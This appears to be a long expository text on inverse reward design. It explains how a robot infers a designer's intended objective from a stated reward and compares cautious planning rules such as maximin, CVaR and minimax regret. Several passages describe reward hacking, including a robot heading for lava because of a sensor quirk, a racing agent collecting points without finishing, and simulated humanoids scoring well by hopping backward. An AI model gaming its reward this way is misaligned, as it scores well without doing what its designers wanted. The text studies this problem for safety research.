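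Z(w) has two terms in this example. When the weights can take any value, it becomes an integral over infinitely many possible rewards, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would have behaved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the likelihood doubly intractable. The robot cannot leave Z(w) out, because its value differs between candidate objectives.

One of their two approximations replaces the integral with a sum over a sample. The robot draws a limited set of alternative rewards, plans with each in the design environment, and records the feature counts. It then estimates Z(w) for each candidate w by summing exp(β w·φ) over the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to include the behavior the robot would have shown if Alice had written w itself. Otherwise, a small sample might contain only behavior that scores poorly under w,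 which would make Z(w) too small and w look too probable.

The other approximation borrows from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. That method assumes a person demonstrates a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w·φ(ξ)), so better trajectories are more likely but mistakes remain possible. The robot works out how it would behave under Alice's reward in the design environment, pretends that she demonstrated this behavior β times, and infers her objective from the demonstrations:

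P(w | u) ∝ P(w) · [exp(w·φ(u)) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β

The integral runs over trajectories, so the robot no longer has to plan separately for every reward Alice might have written. The more the robot trusts her as a designer, the more demonstrations it acts as if it had seen. The drawback is that the robot compares her choice with every possible trajectory, including ones that no reward available to her would have produced.

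### Weights the design environment leaves open

Now give each candidate objective a weight for lava as well. Because the lava count is zero on every route in the design environment, the term w_lava·φ_lava is zero in the numerator of the likelihood and in every term of Z(w). The likelihood depends only on the remaining weights, w_rest. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, then

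P(w_lava, w_rest | u) ∝ P(w_lava) · P(w_rest) · P(u | w_rest)

and summing over w_rest leaves P(w_lava | u) = P(w_lava). The posterior on the lava weight is the prior. If the robot began by giving −100, 0 and +100 a third each, it still gives them a third each, even though it has become 88 percent sure about grass.

The robot has learned that Alice's reward provides no information about lava, not that lava is bad. Whether it avoids lava depends on whether its prior includes objectives that penalize lava and on how it chooses when the candidate objectives conflict. If the prior allowed only positive weights on lava, the robot would have a reason to seek it out.

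The independence condition matters too. Suppose the prior holds that 80 percent of people who dislike grass on their robot's route also dislike lava, against 40 percent of those who do not mind grass. The robot starts out 60 percent sure that Alice dislikes lava. After reading her reward, it is 75 percent sure, entirely because it has learned how she feels about grass. A designer can build in useful guesses about unfamiliar features this way, but they come from the prior and could be wrong.

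The weight on lava can stay uncertain even if the design environment contains lava, because only differences between the available behaviors provide evidence about it. If every route crossed exactly one square of lava, the factor exp(β w_lava) would appear in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), and would cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding a constant to the feature counts of all trajectories leaves the posterior unchanged, both under the exact model and under the approximation with demonstrations.

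The same reasoning covers features that always change together. In another of their examples, the robot has two terrain sensors that agree everywhere in the design environment. Suppose Alice's reward gives 10 points when sensor A reports a target and ignores sensor B. Both sensors report the same number of targets on every design trajectory, so the two weights affect the reward there only through their sum. Weights of 10 and 0 fit as well as 5 and 5, 0 and 10, or 30 and −20. The robot remains as uncertain about how the total divides between the sensors as it was under the prior.

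In the deployment environment, sensor A reads lava as a target and sensor B reads it as grass. A robot that takes Alice's reward literally heads for the lava if the lava is closer than the real target. The candidate rewards that fit hers assign 10 to a square where both sensors report a target, but they disagree about a square where only sensor A does. A cautious robot therefore goes to the real target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this case as a small model of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its stated objective without doing what the designer wanted. They compare it to a racing game in which earning points goes along with winning until the agent finds a way to collect points without finishing.

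A feature can also be present but largely untested. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is tuning an assistant that books flights. She prefers cheap flights but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. The assistant first picks a 6-dollar flight with a layover, so she adds a penalty for layovers. It then picks a 7-dollar nonstop flight, which is what she wants, so she stops. She never thinks about overnight flights because the assistant has not wrongly chosen one since she added the penalty. Her final reward shows that the nonstop flight was the best on offer, but not whether she would pay more to fly by day. The paper addresses this by having her compare rewards that lead to inferior flights.

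### What the designer had no reason to mention

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to pragmatics, the interpretation of an utterance in light of what the speaker could have said instead. Someone who hears "some apples are red" usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Models of this process start with a literal listener, who takes words at face value. A speaker chooses words for their effect on that listener, and a pragmatic listener reasons back from the words to what the speaker meant. In inverse reward design, the literal listener is a robot that maximizes the reward as written, the speaker is Alice, and the pragmatic listener is the robot that infers her true objective.

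The comparison helps explain why Alice's failure to mention lava doesn't show whether she minds it. A penalty for lava would not have changed the behavior she saw in testing. If she disliked grass, however, a penalty for it would have improved that behavior, so leaving it out would be evidence that she did not mind grass.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to ordinary language. In its model, speakers choose what to say so that the listener will act well later. In simulations, speakers who thought mostly about one known situation tended to give instructions, while those who thought about unknown future situations tended to describe what was valuable. The listener therefore has to infer both what the speaker wants and how far ahead the speaker was looking.

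An experiment with human speakers in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) supports this. Pragmatic listeners inferred rewards better than a literal one, but listeners that assumed a fixed horizon did worse than one that inferred the horizon. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot similarly assumes that it knows the design environment. If Alice considered more or fewer situations than the robot assumes, the robot will be wrong about which weights she left open.

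Participants also regularly chose a true description over an utterance that would have earned more reward. A model that considers only how people's words affect behavior can therefore miss some of the information in them. The same might be true when a designer writes weights she believes in.

### How people design rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left studies of human designers for later. Later surveys support the idea that designers test and revise. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers from eight publications described how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had adjusted a linear reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92 percent had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

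Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts design rewards for a small gridworld, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers counted a reward as valid for a layout if an agent planning well with it did as well at the real task as an agent rewarded for the task itself.

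In the easiest layouts, with food and water close together, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but only 14 were valid when food and water were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues see this as support for treating a reward as an observation about what the designer wants, and the 11 rewards that worked in easy layouts but not everywhere fit that description. However, the researchers had asked for a reward that worked in every layout and changed the layout each time a participant trained a new agent, so some rewards may have failed in layouts their designers had tested. Five experts did not produce a valid reward even for the easiest layouts.

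The mistakes also had a common cause. Most participants (83 percent) rated how good each situation was on its own and overlooked that the agent would add up these ratings over time. One gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both. The best policy under that participant's reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. A robot applying inverse reward design would take endless drinking as evidence of what the participant wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model does not account for systematic mistakes like this one.

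The same reward can also produce different behavior in different learners. Booth and colleagues found a reward function that led to a cumulative task score of 232,055 with one learning algorithm and 107 with another. Computing φ(u) therefore requires knowing what behavior the designer saw. If the robot assumes she was watching a nearly perfect planner when she actually saw a half-trained agent, it will infer that she approved behavior she never observed.

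Designers do even worse when they cannot watch a trained agent. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for the food and water task. The practitioners were right 65 percent of the time when they had only the rewards and an expert's ranking of recorded runs, and 55 percent of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the ranking, they were right at least 93 percent of the time.

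Writing the weights themselves is harder. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 practitioners tune eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. They could see the total that their weights gave to each recorded flight and which flights an expert preferred, but they could not train an agent. Some also received a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences. Agents trained with the final rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63 percent of attempts for the group with the score and 20 percent for the group without it. The groups had five and six people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The group without the score had adjusted its weights 50 times on average, so a designer's effort is not good evidence that her reward works.

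### Mistakes the designer did not notice

Krakovna and colleagues object that inverse reward design assumes the stated objective is correct for the design environment. The method can help with a feature that first appears in deployment, but not with a side effect the reward was already causing during design. It can even make such an error worse.

Suppose the design environment did contain lava, and Alice did not notice the robot driving over it. With the figures from the first lava example, the straight route is worth 4 points if lava is harmless and −296 if it is not, and the detour is worth 1. Assume Alice had two rewards to choose from, one leading to each route, and wrote the one for the straight route. With β = 1, she would do so with probability 0.95 if lava were harmless and about 10⁻¹²⁹ if it were not. The robot therefore becomes virtually certain that lava is harmless, whereas it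 would have remained uncertain if the design environment had contained no lava.

A reward can fail in the environment it was written for. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems in which language models write and revise rewards, also examines the human-designed rewards that come with the test environments. For walking and crawling humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped facing backward earned about as much. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

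A designer who saw a robot flailing or hopping backward would presumably revise the reward. The force on the arm is much harder to see on video. In the care tasks, the two raters' judgments of whether a task was complete matched the official scores only weakly. So the assumption behind inverse reward design is least reliable for harms that designers cannot easily observe.

Lowering β makes the robot trust Alice less, but in the lava example β has to fall to about 0.01 before the robot gives even a 9 percent chance to lava being harmful. At that setting, its confidence that she dislikes grass drops from 88 percent to 50.5 percent, so it has learned almost nothing from her reward.

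In this model, a mistake becomes exponentially less likely as the loss it causes grows, but a designer can overlook a feature however dangerous it is. If the robot instead keeps β = 1 but allows a 5 percent chance that Alice picked her reward at random, it gives lava about a 3 percent chance of being harmful and remains 86 percent sure about grass. That 3 percent may be enough to make a robot that plans for the worst avoid lava. The form of the error model therefore matters more here than the value of β.

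### Combining several stated objectives

Designers could also provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the robot multiplies the likelihoods of all these rewards to get a single posterior. In tests in a gridworld and on a robot arm, people took 51.4 percent less time on average than when they had to find one reward that worked in every environment. In new environments, the robot's shortfall from the best possible score was also 69.8 percent smaller.

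The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, which should also be common in practice. But in the gridworld study, the researchers showed participants the desired route and asked for a reward that would produce it. Because the participants did not decide for themselves what mattered, the study does not show how well the method works when designers forget something.

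Multiplying likelihoods can give one oversight a lot of influence. If Alice misses the lava in one environment but writes a reward that avoids it in a second, identical one, the robot still concludes that lava is harmless. With β = 1 and even prior odds, she would have to write a reward that avoids the lava in 98 such environments to outweigh the one she got wrong.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues study this kind of conflict. If two sources disagree because at least one is modeled incorrectly, each candidate objective will be very improbable according to one of them, and the posterior is likely to be meaningless. They want the robot to fall back on a wider range of candidates instead. In one of their examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but her past bookings suggest that she prefers the cheapest. A sensible assistant would also consider the flights in between, and check with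 her before booking.

Their method, multitask inverse reward design, combines behavior instead of multiplying probabilities. It simulates some trajectories from a robot pursuing the first reward and others from a robot pursuing the second, then finds a single reward that would produce the same average feature counts as the combined set. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution over rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, for a planner as random as the simulated robots, every reward in the distribution leads to average feature counts between those of the two originals. Because the true objective is linear in those counts, following any of these rewards is at least as good as following the worse of the two originals.

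This guarantee holds in the environment used for the simulations, and it is only as good as the worse of Alice's two rewards. If one of them sends the robot through lava, the guarantee allows that too. The method also fits one best reward to each mixture of trajectories. If no trajectory touches lava, the fitting procedure sets the lava weight, and the robot loses the range of possible weights that inverse reward design would have kept.

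A variant of the method assumes that either reward could be wrong about any individual feature. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared it with the original in a simulated kitchen where one reward gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Neither reward alone would lead a robot to make pasta. With the original method, the robot turns its flour into dough, which it can use for cake or toast but not for pasta. With the variant, the robot allows for the possibility that both 3s are mistakes and the person wants pasta, so it does not use the flour.

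The two rewards give no evidence about which robot is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the more a robot relies on what its sources agree on, the less protection it has when they are wrong in the same way. This can happen when both rewards come from a designer who never thought of lava, since the two will then agree about lava.

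## Choosing when the objective is uncertain

Inverse reward design gives the robot a set of objectives that Alice might have had in mind, with a probability for each. The robot still has to pick one route, and the best route may differ from one objective to another. Its uncertainty about lava affects which route it picks only if its rule for choosing takes those differences into account.

### Why the average is not cautious

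Suppose the robot can reach its target by a short route, with three steps on dirt and one on lava, or by a long route, with eight steps on dirt. Each step on dirt scores −1. The robot believes the weight for lava is equally likely to be −10, −1 or +8. Both routes end at the target, so the scores below leave out the reward for reaching it.

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava −1 | Lava +8 | Mean score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
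|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −13 | −4 | +5 | −4 | −13 | 5 |
| Long | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | 13 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward takes the short route, because −4 is better than −8. The reward is a weighted sum, so a route's average score is just its score under the average weights:

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

The average lava weight is −1, so the robot drives as if lava were dirt. It would drive the same way if the three candidate weights were −1,000, −1 and +998. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the average ignores the uncertainty their inference recovered.

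Maximizing the average is a sensible rule when the probabilities are reliable, but here they aren't. The probabilities for the lava weight come straight from the prior, and whoever wrote the prior may not have considered lava either.

### Rules that respond to disagreement

Worst-case planning, or maximin, ignores the probabilities and compares the lowest score that any candidate gives each route:

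choose ξ to maximize min_w w·φ(ξ)

The short route could score −13, while the long route never scores below −8, so the robot takes the long route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this worst-case rule, with weights sampled from the posterior as the candidate set.

A variance penalty keeps the average but subtracts something for disagreement. One version uses the standard deviation, SD, and a constant k:

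choose ξ to maximize E[w·φ(ξ)] − k·SD[w·φ(ξ)]

The candidate objectives agree on the long route's score, so subtracting k standard deviations doesn't lower it. The short route's scores have a standard deviation of about 7.35, so it ranks below the long route once k exceeds about 0.54. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a similar switch in a gridworld with one tile of unknown reward. Cutting through the tile had an expected value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. Subtracting two standard deviations lowered the value of cutting through to 2.7, so the agent went around.

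This penalty also counts possible gains as risk. With k = 2, the short route scores about −18.7. If lava were worth +20 instead of +8 under the candidate most favorable to it, the route would score at least as high as before under every candidate, but its penalized score would fall to about −25.1.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids this by averaging only the worst outcomes. At level α it averages the worst 1 − α of the distribution, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5 percent. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a definition that also works for a finite list of candidates:

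CVaR_α[X] = max_σ ( σ − E[max(σ − X, 0)] / (1 − α) )

X is the route's uncertain score, and the maximizing σ is the edge of the bad tail. The worst two thirds of the short route's outcomes are −13 and −4, which average −8.5, slightly worse than the long route. The robot takes the long route whenever the tail covers about 69 percent of the distribution or less. CVaR equals the worst case when the tail is small enough, and the mean when α = 0.

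Brown and colleagues show that a linear program can find the policy with the best conditional value at risk (CVaR) in polynomial time. Their method solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Value at risk, a related measure, is much harder to optimize. It marks only where the tail of worst outcomes begins and does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond that point are.

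A risk measure can only guard against the possibilities the agent applies it to. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tested this with a simulated car whose shortest route ran through a hazard it had little data about. When the car applied CVaR to its single best estimate of the danger, it drove into the hazard while data were scarce. When it used a set of plausible estimates, it went around. The car was uncertain about the chance of a crash rather than its objective, but a robot that applied CVaR to a single inferred reward would have the same problem.

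Minimax regret compares each route with the best one available under the same candidate:

regret(ξ, w) = max_ξ′ w·φ(ξ′) − w·φ(ξ)

The robot picks the route whose largest regret is smallest. If lava is worth −10, the short route scores 5 points less than the long one. If lava is worth +8, the long route scores 13 points less than the short one. The robot therefore takes the short route, which crosses the lava. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) traces the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

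Minimax regret makes the robot avoid lava only if the possible loss from crossing it outweighs the possible gain. If the highest candidate weight for lava is +8, the lowest must be below −18 for the robot to take the long route. If the candidate weights range from −M to +M, with M above 5, the largest regret is M − 5 for the short route and M + 5 for the long one, so the robot crosses the lava however large M is. A designer with no idea whether unfamiliar terrain is good or bad might well choose a symmetric range like this.

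The robot can lower its largest expected regret further by choosing at random. If it takes the short route with probability 13/18, its expected regret is at most about 3.6 under any candidate. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, note that this kind of hedging generally requires random choices. But the lower figure is an average over the robot's random choice, so on any one trip the robot could still lose 5 or 13 points, depending on the route it takes.

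Regret can also be hard to compute. According to *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026), Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that minimizing worst-case regret under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The difficulty comes from reward sets with a huge number of extreme points. The problem is much easier with a short list of candidate rewards, because the agent can find the best plan for each one separately and then compare.

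### What counts as zero

Worst-case planning compares −13 under one objective with −8 under another, which makes sense only if the two objectives share a zero point. The inference doesn't guarantee that they do. Adding 100 points to every route under one candidate objective can change the worst-case choice, even though it doesn't change which route that candidate favors. It doesn't change the expected-reward choice either, because every route's average rises equally.

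One remedy is to pick a reference point with feature counts c and subtract its score under each candidate:

choose ξ to maximize min_w [w·φ(ξ) − w·c]

The table applies this to the two routes, with the candidates in the same order as before.

| Reference point | Short route | Long route | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | −5, +4, +13 | 0, 0, 0 | Long |
| Short route | 0, 0, 0 | +5, −4, −13 | Short |

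The reference route scores zero under every candidate, so a robot planning for the worst case leaves it only for a route that scores at least zero under all of them. The long route scores higher than the short one under the candidate with lava at −10, but lower under the other two. The robot therefore stays on whichever route the designer made the reference. If that route crosses lava, the robot's caution keeps it from going around.

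Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. One is the initial state, which gives staying put a score of zero under every candidate. The robot then tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about everything else. Suppose waiting carries no penalty and every candidate values the target at 10 points. The long route scores 2, so the robot sets off. If one candidate valued the target at only 5, the long route could score −3, and the robot would stay at the start. Like penalties that compare the world with inaction, this reference point helps only where standing still is safe.

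Another reference point is φ(u), the average feature counts under Alice's reward in the design environment. These counts include no lava, so candidates that differ only in their lava weight give the reference the same score. Subtracting that score shifts all the scores in the example equally, so the robot still takes the long route. In general, this reference makes the robot fall back on behavior that resembles what Alice saw in testing.

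Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared each trajectory with all the others, by subtracting

c_w = log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ

The result is the log of the probability that a somewhat random planner with objective w would choose that trajectory. The integral is largest for candidates that offer a lot of reward, so subtracting it roughly corrects for differences in how much reward the candidates offer. If the two routes are the only trajectories, the lowest scores are about −5 for the short route and −13 for the long one, so the robot takes the short route, as it does under minimax regret. The rules are closely related because minimax regret subtracts the best available score under each candidate, and c_w is a smoothed version of that maximum.

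In a preliminary comparison, the feature counts from the design environment worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of their environments, which meant the robot could usually find a route in the new environment that resembled its old routes. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. A robot that had to cross unfamiliar terrain to do its job would have no such route.

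Brown and colleagues found a similar effect when their agent learned from a demonstration. In their gridworld, the demonstrator crossed white cells and avoided red ones, but the demonstration did not show how bad red was. An agent that maximized the CVaR of its own score took a shortcut through a red cell, because some of the likely objectives penalized white cells as well. When the agent measured its score relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely at the most cautious setting. The demonstrator had visited only white cells, so any objective that heavily penalized red gave the shortcut a much lower score than the demonstrator's path.

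Minimax regret removes the arbitrary zero, because a constant added to all of one candidate's scores cancels out, but it still depends on each candidate's arbitrary scale. Multiplying all of one candidate's weights by ten leaves its ranking of the routes unchanged. Doing this to the candidate with lava at −10, however, raises the short route's largest regret from 5 to 50, and the robot switches to the long route. Worst-case planning also depends on scale, so both rules require someone to decide how much a point under one objective is worth under another.

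### A worst case for each route or for each step

The robot can look for the worst candidate once for the whole route, or again at every step:

per trajectory: choose ξ to maximize min_w Σₜ w·φ(sₜ)

per time step: choose ξ to maximize Σₜ min_w w·φ(sₜ)

The trajectory rule and the step rule can differ when a route crosses more than one unfamiliar terrain. Suppose the robot has never seen ash or ice. Under one candidate objective, ash is worth −10 and ice +8, and under the other the values are reversed. A path that crosses each once scores −2 under both candidates, so its worst case under the trajectory rule is −2. The step rule takes the worst value at each time step, which is −10 for ash under one candidate and −10 for ice under the other. The total is −20, a score that neither candidate gives the path. If the alternative were a detour that scored −5, the robot would cross both terrains under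 the trajectory rule and take the detour under the step rule.

The trajectory rule is more faithful to the candidates, but the problem is then no longer an ordinary Markov decision process, because the reward for a state depends on how the agent got there. If the robot has crossed neither terrain, its worst-case total is 0, and stepping on ice lowers it by 10, to −10. If the robot has already crossed ash, its worst-case total is −10, and the same step raises it by 8, to −2.

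Standard planning methods, which give each state a single value and work backward from the end, work here only if the state also records the past. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, study objectives that depend on how often an agent visits each state in ways a simple sum cannot express. They note that the best policy for such an objective generally depends on history. They reformulate the problem in terms of the agent's visits, which makes it an ordinary decision process again, and then search ahead from the current situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead suggest a linear program that optimizes the whole trajectory at once. The best plan can also depend on the starting state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with uncertain rewards in which no single policy is optimal from every starting state,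 whereas an ordinary decision process always has one.

Taking the worst case separately at each step gives every state a fixed pessimistic reward, so ordinary planning works again, but the resulting behavior is too cautious. According to *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023), treating the uncertainty in each state separately can keep a car from approaching its goal. Regan and Boutilier object that, for minimax regret, this separation gives an imaginary adversary too much power by letting it change the reward at every stage.

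Rigter and colleagues propose a compromise in which the adversary can switch candidates only every n steps. With n = 1, this is the step rule. Larger values of n come closer to the trajectory rule but take more computation. On the path over ash and ice, the compromise would give the true worst case of −2 if both crossings fell in the same block of n steps.

Even so, the step rule was substantially more reliable in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison. They suspect this is because they used a limited sample of weights. The step rule needs only one sample in which lava is bad, and it can use a different sample for each other terrain. The trajectory rule needs a single sample in which every terrain is bad. If four unfamiliar terrains were each bad in a third of the samples, independently, only about one sample in 81 would have all four bad. If so, the step rule's extra pessimism made up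 for gaps in the sample, which is a practical reason to use it but not evidence that its scores are right.

### Missing out on good surprises

Worst-case planning makes the robot safe by having it give up opportunities. If lava turns out to be worth +8, the robot on the long route has given up 13 points. Probabilities don't affect this choice. A robot that saw a 99 percent chance that lava was worth +8 and a 1 percent chance that it was worth −10 would expect about +4.8 from the short route and would still take the long one. Raising the +8 to +800 would not change its choice either.

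Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this limitation and expect the robot will need to ask its designer follow-up questions. How serious the limitation is depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that encounters an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, because a mistake could be catastrophic. A mistake by the vacuuming robot would do much less harm, and if it avoids every new pattern it leaves part of the floor dirty. Even a car can be too cautious, for instance if it never merges onto a busy highway.

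Worst-case planning can also fail to protect against anything. Suppose the robot adds a fourth candidate, under which any trip is a disaster and both routes score −100. Each route's lowest score is now −100, so the robot has no reason to prefer the long one and is no longer cautious about lava. The new candidate doesn't change the choice under minimax regret, because both routes have zero regret under that candidate.

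Regan and Boutilier compared maximin and minimax regret in a program that learns a user's reward by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reward for an action in some state is at least 5. After each answer, the program used one of the two rules to compute a new policy. In one pair of conditions, it asked next about the uncertain rewards that mattered most to its current solution.

The experiments used 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. Minimax regret took fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy, and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. Its policies came much closer to the true optimum than the maximin policies did. Except at the very start, they also had better worst-case scores, even though maximin policies are chosen to maximize those scores, because minimax regret had led to more useful questions.

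The difference in questioning was clearest in a problem about allocating computing resources to two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Under minimax regret, the program asked about 12 percent of them, and its largest possible regret was almost zero after 200 questions. Under maximin, the questions covered just over 68 percent. However, maximin required less computation.

These results support minimax regret for a program that can keep asking questions, but they are weaker evidence for cases like the lava. In the random problems, Regan and Boutilier drew the true rewards uniformly from a fixed interval, so no state was a rare disaster. Part of the advantage also came from the questions rather than the choice of policy, and a robot facing unfamiliar terrain may have nobody to ask.

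More recent work has used minimax regret against goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal because that goal usually leads to the same behavior as the right one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse can do well by learning to go there. An adversary that selects mazes with high regret will choose ones where the cheese is elsewhere, because a mouse that runs to the corner in those mazes scores far less than it could have.

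They prove two results for goals whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. If at most a fraction ε of training situations distinguish the goals, a policy can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still be within ε of the best average score. By contrast, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is within ε of optimal on any mix of the situations available to the adversary.

In the experiments, ordinary training on random mazes taught the mouse to look in the corner unless about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all worked when the share was 1 percent, and some worked below that. But they depend on good estimates of regret. In a harder game with keys and chests, one did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged how much reward was available.

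Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried maximin, using an adversary to pick the mazes where the mouse scored lowest. About 80 percent of the mazes in the adversary's collection had cheese the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary training mazes. The mouse could earn nothing in a maze with unreachable cheese, whatever it did, and it failed to learn to perform well even in normal mazes. As with the fourth candidate, the worst case provided no basis for choosing between actions.

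The guarantee for minimax regret does not carry over to the lava robot. The mouse sees each maze and receives the true reward during training, so a policy with no regret in any maze is possible. The lava robot never sees the true objective. Any route it takes falls short under some candidate objective, and minimax regret only limits the shortfall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward may itself be wrong in rare situations, which inverse reward design tries to address.

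### Setting the degree of caution

A designer who finds expected reward too bold and the worst case too timid can mix them. Brown and colleagues maximize

m · (mean score) + (1 − m) · (CVaR of the score)

where m runs from 0, for full caution, to 1, for none. If the tail in the two-route example is the worst third, the robot switches from the long route to the short one when m passes 5/9, or about 0.56. In a test on factory machines, neglecting an old machine was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive. With m = 1, the agent never replaced any parts. With m = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. In between, it could avoid much of the risk at a small cost in average performance. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions, which most real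 robots have.

Santos and colleagues use the entropic risk measure, which has a single setting, written here as θ. For an uncertain cost z, it is

(1/θ) · ln E[exp(θz)]

When θ is near 0, this is close to the average cost, and as θ grows it approaches the worst case. In the example, the robot switches to the long route at about θ = 0.175. The exponential gives extra weight to very bad outcomes while still accounting for their probability.

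Even plain worst-case planning has a setting of this kind, the sample size, when the candidates are sampled. Suppose the posterior gives a 3 percent probability to lava being harmful. A sample of 20 weights then has about a 46 percent chance of including a harmful one, and a sample of 100 has about a 95 percent chance. The sample size therefore determines how likely the robot is to avoid lava, though the designer may think of it as a matter of computing time.

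The designer still has to choose a setting for each of these methods. One suggestion is to make the agent less cautious as its uncertainty shrinks. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) describes an agent that plans against a range of possible environments and narrows the range as it learns, so it moves gradually from near worst-case planning toward ordinary reward maximization. This makes sense when the uncertainty is about how the world behaves, because experience reduces it. But a robot does not learn how much Alice minds lava by driving around, so its caution would fade only if it had other evidence about her objective.

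Another approach is to adjust caution after seeing what goes wrong. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give the agent a number a that sets how aggressively it acts, and update it after every decision:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the loss the agent has just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, ε is the average loss the designer will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustments. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a complete failure lowers a by 0.095 and a step without loss raises it by 0.005, so the agent needs 19 such steps to regain the boldness it lost through one failure.

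Lekeufack and colleagues prove that the average loss after t steps is at most

ε + ((a₁ − a_safe)/η + K)/t

so any excess over ε shrinks toward zero as time passes. The proof does not require the agent's predictions to be accurate. It does require a safe setting, a_safe, such that K steps at or below it always bring the average loss over those steps to ε or less. A starting value that is not too far below a_safe completes the conditions.

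They tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. A planner that ignored the pedestrians crossed in 8.6 seconds but hit one. The most conservative planner never reached its goal. At three of the four adjustment speeds they tried, the adjustable planner crossed in 16.2 to 17.4 seconds without a collision, but at the slowest it collided. The test used a single recorded scene, but it shows that a robot can become more or less careful as needed without a designer fixing the level of caution in advance.

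The robot got constant feedback from the pedestrians on how close it was to trouble, but it would get no warning before touching lava. A guarantee about the average loss doesn't help much if the robot burns on its first mistake. The adjustments also make the robot less cautious after every step without a loss, so after months on dirt and grass without incident, it would be at its least cautious when it reached the lava. The designer also has to write the loss function, and may leave lava out of it just as she left it out of the reward. A variant sets the level of caution in advance from past cases, but its guarantee requires the new case to be statistically interchangeable with the old ones, which the first encounter with lava is not.

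## Experiments with agents that avoid the unfamiliar

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design combined with worst-case planning in Lavaland, a gridworld where they counted how often a robot drove into lava its designer had not thought of. Later researchers ran related tests in a simulated village, in traffic and pandemic simulators, and on a full-size off-road vehicle. In most of these tests, the unfamiliar thing was something the robot should avoid, so a robot that avoided everything new would also have done well.

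### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated their maps at random, favoring layouts in which neighboring squares have the same terrain. The design maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava, which keeps the same ratio of dirt to grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

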